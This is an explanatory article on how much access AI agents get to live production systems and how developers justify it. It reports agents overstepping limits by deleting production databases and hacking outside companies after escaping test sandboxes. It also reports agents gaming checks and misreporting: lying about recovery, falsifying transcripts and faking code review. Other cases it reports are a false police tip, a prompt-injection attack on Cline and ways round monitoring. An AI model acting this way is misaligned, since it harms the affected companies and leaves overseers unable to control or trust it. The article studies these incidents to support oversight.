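# Giving AI agents access to internal production systems: how much to grant, and the safety case for it

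## What it means to give an AI agent access to production systems

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person dictating each step. A production system is a live system that people or other systems depend on, such as the database behind an online shop, rather than a copy used for development or testing. Software companies increasingly let agents write code that runs on production systems, investigate faults in them, and sometimes change them directly. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, give their own newest models this kind of access, including to the systems that produce the next model.

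Much of an agent's usefulness depends on access to production systems, since an agent that can only suggest a repair still needs an engineer to carry it out. The same access means the agent can do harm, either by mistake, because it lacks skill or information, or through misalignment, where the model pursues something its developer did not intend.

### How an agent's command reaches a live system

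A language model on its own only produces text. It can act only because a surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, finds commands in that text and runs them on a computer.

Suppose an online shop keeps each customer's name in a single database column, and an engineer asks an agent to split it into a given name and a family name. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools, in this case a single tool that runs database commands. The model replies with a command to list the columns of the customer table. The harness passes this command to the database with a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves to a system that its holder may act. The database checks the credential, looks up what that login may do, runs the command and returns the list. The harness adds the list to the text the model has received so far and calls the model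 again. The model uses the list to propose its next command. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message or the harness stops it.

The agent finishes the job over a handful of turns. It adds two empty columns, fills them from the old one, checks a sample of rows and then deletes the old column. Every step before the deletion is reversible, meaning that someone can easily restore the earlier state. If the split went wrong, they can delete the new columns and still have the original names. Deleting the old column is irreversible, or nearly so. If the agent split "Maria del Carmen Ruiz" in the wrong place, the correct name survives only in a backup, and last night's backup has no entry for a customer who signed up this morning. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the command, the backups and how soon somebody notices a mistake. Reading data can be irreversible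 too. If an agent sends the customer list to an outside address, the database is unchanged, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

The engineers who set up the harness control access at several points in this loop, all outside the model. They choose the harness's tools and its credential, which determines the database that commands reach. A command to delete a column is the same on the test copy and the live system; only the address and login differ. The engineers also decide whether the harness runs every command immediately or holds some at an approval step until a person or program allows them.

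The credential usually permits more than the task requires. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, a login must own a table to change its columns, and the owner of a table can also delete it. A credential that lets an agent split the names therefore also lets it delete the customer records. Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The example suggests why engineers find this rule easier to state than to follow, since systems do not always offer permissions as narrow as the task.

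Many agents also have a tool that runs any command on the machine where they work. These agents can access whatever that machine holds or can contact, including credentials that somebody left in a file for another purpose. An estimate of worst-case damage has to count all the access an agent can obtain, including access nobody meant to give it.

Engineers commonly contain this in two ways. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to stop what runs inside it from reaching anything outside. The agent could rehearse the whole job there on a copy of the table, but the real change still has to happen on the live one. A monitor is a program or person that reviews an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, for signs of harm. A monitor can save the old column only if it checks the command before it runs, though one that reads the logs an hour later can still help by reporting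 the deletion.

An agent can also reach the live database without a database credential, by writing code for the shop's own software. Once someone merges that code into the shared codebase, automated systems at many companies install it on the live servers, where it runs with the servers' credentials. An agent that may only propose code therefore has indirect access to production, and the safeguard is the review before the merge.

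### What AI developers have that other companies lack

A frontier developer has customer databases and billing systems, like other companies. It also has model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Its training clusters are large groups of specialised chips, and a single training run may occupy thousands of machines. It also has the tests it uses to check whether a model is dangerous, and the code and data that will train the next one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these among the sensitive systems that a developer's internal models can often reach, along with the company's security controls.

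Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the model. Internally deployed systems can be very different from the ones customers use. A public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal research system may be able to do so, and may also read private codebases, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other internal AI systems. They add that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because these are more useful for research.

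Someone who stole a model's weights could strip out its safety training and run it beyond the developer's control. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside machine would have the same effect. Developers treat the weights as a special case. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists, among Anthropic's controls, approval by two people for access to weights and a cap on how much data can leave the network.

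An agent can also harm the next model without stealing anything, and this harm is harder to see. Developers train models partly on text that earlier models wrote, and partly by having them attempt tasks while a program, often itself an AI model, scores the results. Agents now help build all of this. Delaney and colleagues describe how an agent could poison the synthetic training data, practice tasks or tests, or corrupt the training code or AI graders. Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a slow grader, and its faster version gives full marks to programs that hide a failed test. The next model attempts thousands of tasks scored by that grader and is repeatedly rewarded for hiding failures, so the agent changes how the model behaves without modifying it directly.

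A bad change to training data is worse than one that breaks an online shop because it takes longer to notice. Customers complain within minutes when a checkout page goes down, but the effects of bad training data show up, if at all, only in the behaviour of a model trained on it later. The developer would look for those effects with safety tests that the same agent may have been able to edit. The new model may then help build its own successor.

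Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from its own models, covers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe. The blogger Zvi (2026) lists them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Four concern safety research or future models: doing deliberately poor work across safety research, undermining particular pieces of it, planting hidden weaknesses in code to help later misaligned models, and poisoning later models' training data. The other four include a model copying itself out of the company and a lasting unauthorised deployment inside it.

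Zvi objects that the analysis covers only intentional harm, not sloppy code or honest mistakes. Delaney and colleagues limit their guide in a similar way. That limit makes sense for research on misalignment, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much access to grant. In the grader example, an accidental bug would do as much damage to the next model as sabotage, and a rule that no agent may change a grader without review would catch both.

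The newest models also tend to get this access before anyone outside the company has examined them. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, according to Delaney and colleagues. Zvi notes that the August report describes another model, somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5, that the company plans to keep for internal use only.

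### How far internal use has gone

The most frequently cited measure is the share of new code that AI writes. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recorded this forecast when Google was reporting a little over a quarter. Amodei later said the prediction had come true on many teams at Anthropic, though not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average for merged code nearer 50%.

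That gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The August Risk Report, as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into production codebases. Other developers describe their use less precisely. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes Google as reporting AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code" and OpenAI as calling it part of day-to-day research and development.

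Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Benzinga reports that the company judged its research to be significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. More importantly for access, the share of merged code written by AI doesn't show who could have stopped it. Engineers can keep tight control when that share is 80% if they read each change closely. But if they skim because the code arrives faster than anyone can read it, the agents have something close to direct access to production.

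Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up, and it already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. When the company examined past incidents on claude.ai, it found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. That makes the reviewer a useful filter for mistakes, but the exercise tested for bugs that engineers had overlooked, so it provides little evidence about whether the reviewer would catch a flaw that an agent had deliberately hidden.

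Agents also work directly on live systems. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company would normally have expected it to take two to three days. The case illustrates why engineers grant such access. The agent needed to try things on the affected system during an incident, when a slow approval process would have done the most harm.

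The best evidence of what agents may do across the industry comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored the agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check.

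The law firm Akerman, in its account of the METR report, says the agents did this work with permissions and oversight comparable to a human employee's. METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or require human review during those weeks. One company did give its agents separate login credentials with their own access limits.

Treating an agent like an employee is less cautious than it sounds, because companies give employees broad permissions partly in reliance on restraints outside the computer system. An employee works at human speed, has a job and a reputation to lose, and will often ask a colleague before deleting something unfamiliar. An agent can issue hundreds of commands while a person issues a few, and an engineer can start many agents at once. An agent that uses an engineer's login also gets every permission the engineer has accumulated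 over the years, and the system's logs may show only the engineer's name. Separate credentials at least make it possible to give the agent fewer permissions and to tell afterwards which of the two acted.

METR's observations date from early 2026, and practices have since changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

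### The decision

Delaney and colleagues argue that whenever a developer internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, it should write a risk report and argue why the model is safe to deploy. The fullest form of such an argument is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The use and setting matter because nobody can show that an agent is safe in general. For example, an argument that an agent can safely read logs does not apply once the same agent can delete training jobs.

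Whoever grants access therefore has to decide which actions an agent may take, on which systems, with what checks, and on what evidence. The shop might let the agent add and fill columns in the live customer table unattended, but require a person to compare the old and new names before the agent deletes anything. The evidence might be a clean rehearsal on a copy and a backup that someone has tried to restore. A clean rehearsal is much weaker evidence for an agent that can edit the grader of the next model, because it shows that the agent can do the job but not whether it would do the same job when the change was real and nobody was checking.

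## What has gone wrong when agents had access

AI agents have deleted live databases, broken into other companies' systems and sent a false tip to the police. The causes are mistakes, misalignment, prompt injection and misuse. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. The model receives them in the same stream of text as its user's request and may follow them. Misuse is when a person, usually an employee or contractor, uses a model or agent for something the company forbids.

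How to prevent a failure depends on what kind it is. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a misaligned model, or a dishonest employee using a model, can do more damage as the model becomes more capable. Limiting access helps whatever the kind of failure, because a credential without permission to delete a database can't be used to delete it. This is useful since engineers often can't tell afterwards which kind of failure occurred.

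### Mistakes on live systems

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had access to a file containing a token for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, and the token also worked on the production system. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion request, which needed no approval. By Crane's account, the request deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

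Reports conflict on the date of the deletion. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), dated 25 April, puts it on a Friday afternoon, which makes it 24 April. That fits Crane's post, which says it happened "yesterday afternoon" and follows events over 30 hours. But 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes a post from the following Monday in which Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, wrote of an incident "we saw yesterday". Cooper was probably counting from the day Crane's account spread.

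They also conflict on the recovery, because the facts changed. Railway first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* later reported that the company had restored the data, "apparently in full". Railway had used a separate set of "disaster backups", which it keeps in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and had published an explanation by Tuesday 28 April. PocketOS therefore had its data back within about four days, but only because the agent's request did not touch those backups.

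Either a token that worked only on the staging environment or a delay before deletion would have prevented the whole loss. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and has since extended the delay to the kind of request the agent sent.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. The list is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model answers such a question by writing a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and has no separate record of what led to the action. The list does suggest that the agent had the rules in its instructions when it sent the request, and that they did not prevent the deletion.

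The same thing had happened nine months earlier on Replit, a service that builds and hosts software with an AI agent. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent had write access to the live database and deleted it anyway, along with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it. The freeze was only one part of the model's input, and the model could fail to follow it. A login without permission to write to the live database would have enforced the freeze. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about recovery, a short outage could have become a permanent loss.

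Anthropic had a similar accident, described in Section 5.2.5 of its August 2026 Risk Report and summarised by rud.is. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The company found out because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The simplest limit would have been a credential that let each agent delete only jobs it had started. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, though Zvi quotes its admission that monitoring still doesn't cover all use of such clusters.

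An agent can also cause an accident on a system it never touches. In March 2026 The Information reported that an engineer at Meta had asked an agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed large amounts of company and user data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Requiring approval before the agent posted might have caught the bad advice. Requiring two people to approve any widening of access to sensitive data would have worked wherever the advice came from.

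### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In all but the Meta case, someone had given the agent access to a live system or left a key to one within its reach. The agents in the most serious incident of 2026 were not supposed to have such access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

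The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and return a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had left off several of the safeguards it applies to the models its customers use, in order to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents shared one service, an internal server from which they could install software packages.

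Trouble with that server had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training whose tasks depended on unavailable files started leaving notes for one another on it. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both at around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the volume of agent activity brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

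Within two days the agents had a new message board and route to the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, but the change never reached a live system.

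METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the motive. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. They went to Hugging Face for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include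 the check, so the attack gained them nothing.

METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because agents that already had the answers kept going for days. Under that explanation, the incident is also a clear case of misaligned action. Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

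The tests made this behaviour more likely. METR found that some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

Other agents attacked OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July, agents in one test run gained full control of the machine that hosted their sandbox. In a separate run the same day, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights over the package server. From there they gained administrator rights over a cluster that supported OpenAI's research sandboxes, and obtained access tokens for the services that store secrets and manage identities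 in its cloud. They also created network connections that may have exposed a limited part of this infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products, but it trains and tests its models in this environment, so agents that controlled it could have affected later models.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to AI-assisted screening of its security logs, which later helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. The company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, almost eight weeks after its own staff had first seen agents on the internet. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began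 rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of models responsible for most of the activity, but on 29 July it found another copy running.

A package server that could not contact the internet would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. It would not have protected OpenAI's cluster, which needed stronger separation between the machines running the agents and the systems that administer them. Halting the tests on 27 June until somebody understood the alert might have prevented both incidents.

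METR's investigation independently supports only part of this account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to look only at events up to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the description of what agents did to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July comes from OpenAI alone.

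### Other agents that acted outside their tests

The events at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and nobody noticed at the time.

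That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth case in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

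The Anthropic cases are harder to classify than OpenAI's. Claude had false information about where it was, so attacking a real system was partly a mistake. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company also found fault with the models' reasoning, because they interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions and were reckless in continuing to try. Whichever explanation matters more, checking that the test machines could not reach the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

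The Next Web concludes more broadly that developers have poor control over the places where they remove frontier models' safeguards, and that the models are not escaping. That describes Anthropic's incidents well, because the models were connected to the internet from the start. It fits OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The same article mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, which makes Meta a third developer with the same kind of failure.

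The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had this problem too in late July, when it deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of the 122 runs, agents acted against real targets. OpenAI puts the total at 19 actions, two by its GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. A list of permitted addresses would have confined the agents to their assigned targets. The case is also a warning for companies that rely on review before merging agents' code, because the agent tried to fake the review.

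Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, goes beyond tests of hacking ability and sorts further cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that the forms included visa applications and a false murder tip to police. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

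Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That seems fair as a measure of the damage, but the false tip required only the ability to browse the web and submit a form. Requiring approval before an agent submits anything to a real website would have prevented it. The cases in which Claude got around a fee or a tool limit are more like the events at OpenAI, where the agent also treated a restriction as an obstacle.

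### Planted instructions and misuse by staff

Prompt injection against agents with real access is easy to produce in tests, but there are fewer documented cases of actual loss. One of the clearest involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. The project used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and that agent could run commands in the automated build system. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an outsider could obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline by putting instructions to the sorting agent in the title of a bug report. The project removed the agent soon after Khan's disclosure, but its first attempt to replace the credentials left a working one in place. Eight days later somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another agent program on users' machines. It stayed up for about eight hours, and people downloaded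 it roughly 4,000 times.

The sorting agent needed only to read reports and attach labels. If its credential had allowed only that, and it had run in a system separate from the one that published releases, the planted instructions would at worst have led to a wrong label.

Anthropic's August Risk Report gives reasonable evidence that hijacking agents through injection is difficult on a large scale. As rud.is explains, anyone who could reliably hijack other people's agents could use them to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and no significant operation of this kind has come to light. This is much weaker evidence that a single attacker would fail to get one company's release credentials, since that attacker needs to succeed only once.

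Planted instructions can also come from other agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents stopped because it concluded that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. No outsider was involved, but the weakness was the same, because the agent accepted an order from a source with no authority to give it.

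Misuse by staff is the least documented of the four. The best-documented example at a frontier developer involves contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic. In April 2026, according to rud.is, some of them exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, then a restricted model, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that no one had reached model weights or customer data. A key that covered only the models needed for labelling would not have given them access to the restricted model.

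The contractors used a model without authorization, but they did not turn an agent against a live system. If an employee did that, it might be hard to tell whether the employee had directed the agent or it had gone wrong by itself, particularly if the agent used the employee's login. Anthropic likewise could not check its explanation for the deleted cluster jobs, because it had no record of what the agent had been doing.

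### What recurs

In most of these cases, the agent had more access than anyone had chosen to give it for the task. A token in another file let Crane's staging agent delete the production database, which Crane had not decided to allow. OpenAI's agents started with access to a package server and collected credentials from public datasets, Hugging Face's servers and files left behind by earlier agents. In both cases, an estimate of worst-case damage based on the permissions of the agent's own login would have been far too low.

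Many of the agents were also stuck. OpenAI's agents first misused the package server when their tasks depended on files they couldn't get, and later when the test itself was impossible. Claude's workarounds began when it ran into a fee or a tool limit. An agent with broad access is therefore particularly risky when its task is blocked, and missing files and failed logins are common in ordinary engineering work. Written rules did little to help at these points. The Replit agent had been explicitly told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that they were out of bounds.

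Companies often learned what had happened from the damage or from somebody else. Anthropic noticed the missing jobs but not the unmonitored agents, and it looked for break-ins in its tests only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. OpenAI had early warnings in late May and on 27 June, but the people who saw them did not stop the activity. Discovery took anywhere from hours, for a deleted database, to seven months, for an intrusion that left Anthropic's own systems running normally. Failures with no obvious symptoms go undetected longer, and these would include a corrupted grader or training dataset.

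### How far the record can be trusted

These incidents are public mostly because someone chose to publish them. Crane was angry and wrote a post. Anthropic and OpenAI released long reports, partly because other companies or outside evaluators already knew some of the facts. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details from its October report to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Stan reports that the White House now requires disclosure, which may make the record less dependent on voluntary publication. For now, a developer that has published many incidents may be searching harder than one that has published none.

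METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, agents both exceeded the task and engaged in some form of deception. The catalogue deliberately excludes honest mistakes, so it can't show how common they are compared with misaligned actions. Even detailed logs can be an unreliable record of what agents did. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack, all on a small scale. To read the rest, it relied heavily on AI agents it called "often-unreliable".

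No company publishes how many of its agents' actions on live systems went well, so outsiders can't calculate how often agents fail in ordinary work. The available rates come from tests. The UK institute's agents attacked real targets in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic found four break-ins across hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which gave Claude no opportunity for one. Neither figure applies to an agent that repairs a database for its employer. The setting also matters. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym after the incident, it found that the instructions and harness its ChatGPT customers get could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

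## Who decides on access, and under which rules

An agent can get access to a production system in three ways. The company may review a new model before staff start using it, or it may have a standing policy for a class of systems, such as a rule that no agent may change anyone's permissions. Or the agent may inherit the access of the employee who starts it.

An agent's access can depend on a model review, a standing policy and the permissions of the person who starts it. Suppose a developer clears a new model for coding after a review, and has a standing policy that keeps agents away from model weights. An engineer then starts an agent that runs on the new model. The agent has the engineer's permissions, so it can delete other people's training jobs. The review covered the model and the policy covered the weights, but nobody decided whether the agent should be able to delete those jobs.

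### Reviewing a model before internal use

Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before internal use began on 24 February 2026. Staff then used the model across much of the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) lists research, model training, security and deployment safeguards among the model's uses, some of them without frequent human interaction.

A day is enough to run automated tests and read some of the results, but not to learn how a model behaves over weeks of real work. Anthropic's April assessment relied partly on evidence from pilot internal use, which can't be gathered until some staff are using the model. Six weeks after internal use began, the company concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors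 posed no significant danger with a model of this ability, but that the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable models.

A short review is therefore better suited to approving a limited trial than general use. Anthropic had made such reviews a named part of its safety work by August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on its "pre-internal-deployment review process".

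A company can also withdraw a model after approving it. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office wrote that OpenAI had quarantined the internal research model at the centre of its July incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. The office asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic's policy lets the company decide whether and when a pause is appropriate.

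### Standing policies and inherited access

Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls. A rule like this stops an agent from simply granting itself or another agent more access, and it does not depend on predicting how a particular model will behave. But Anthropic acknowledged that the model still had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company had considered, and that limited access alone could not rule out any of them.

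Standing policies also cover the accounts that agents and employees use. From April 2026, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort that reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data. Anthropic explained that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring. When employees have fewer permanent permissions, their agents also inherit fewer.

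An agent can inherit a person's access without anyone making a decision about the agent. When an engineer logs in at a terminal and starts an agent there, every command the agent sends carries the engineer's credentials. The company approved those credentials for a person, perhaps years earlier and for a different job. The agent may also inherit settings that determine whether its work is monitored and whether it must ask before acting.

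Employees could run agents with weaker safeguards by accident even at a company with a formal review process. Anthropic said on 31 August 2026 that it was building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations", so it did not yet have a complete technical barrier against this. Telling staff which settings to use would not be enough, because someone who makes this mistake doesn't know there is a decision to make.

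Settings can also spread beyond the people they were meant for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off the bioweapon filters and the logging of flagged conversations on platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, many with weak screening, had vetted them. These were conversations rather than agents acting on live systems, but an agent's permissions can spread the same way if a setting made for one group becomes the default for another.

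### What the developers' own policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The policy relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some of those it uses only internally.

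This duty covers an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. It always covers a model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes a similar determination about a model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days.

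The 30 days run from the determination, not from the first day of use. Anthropic published its risk update for Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began. Under the current rule, that would be on time if the company had made its determination on or after 8 March, 12 days into internal use. The policy therefore allows staff to use a model before the public analysis exists, and the company controls when the 30 days start.

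The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) give final approval to each Risk Report. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the danger.

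The same two officials propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy. Several provisions make misuse of this discretion easier to notice. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An outside organisation checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. Each Risk Report must also review internal deployments of the riskier models since the last report and discuss whether those decisions still seem reasonable. These provisions help expose a bad decision afterwards, but none requires a second body to agree before an internal deployment begins.

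Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter as written. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect the day internal use of Mythos Preview began, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, largely because of what competitors might do.

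Anthropic recommends that any developer whose agents have access to sensitive systems make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that greatly increases the chance of catastrophe. It expects this argument to involve limits on what models can reach, code review, monitoring and evidence about the models' behaviour. Anthropic itself commits to describing its models, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet its own recommendation, but does not guarantee it.

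The older approach was to promise action once a model crossed a threshold, which is difficult to apply when nobody can measure the threshold reliably. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its later frontier models whether or not they crossed the threshold. Regular reports may be more useful when measurement is unreliable, but they are less useful to an outsider who wants to know in advance what access the company would refuse.

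Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. Zvi expects any frontier developer to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. The same developer would probably treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically had not. If that is right, published thresholds are a weaker guide to a company's decisions than the judgement of the people who apply them.

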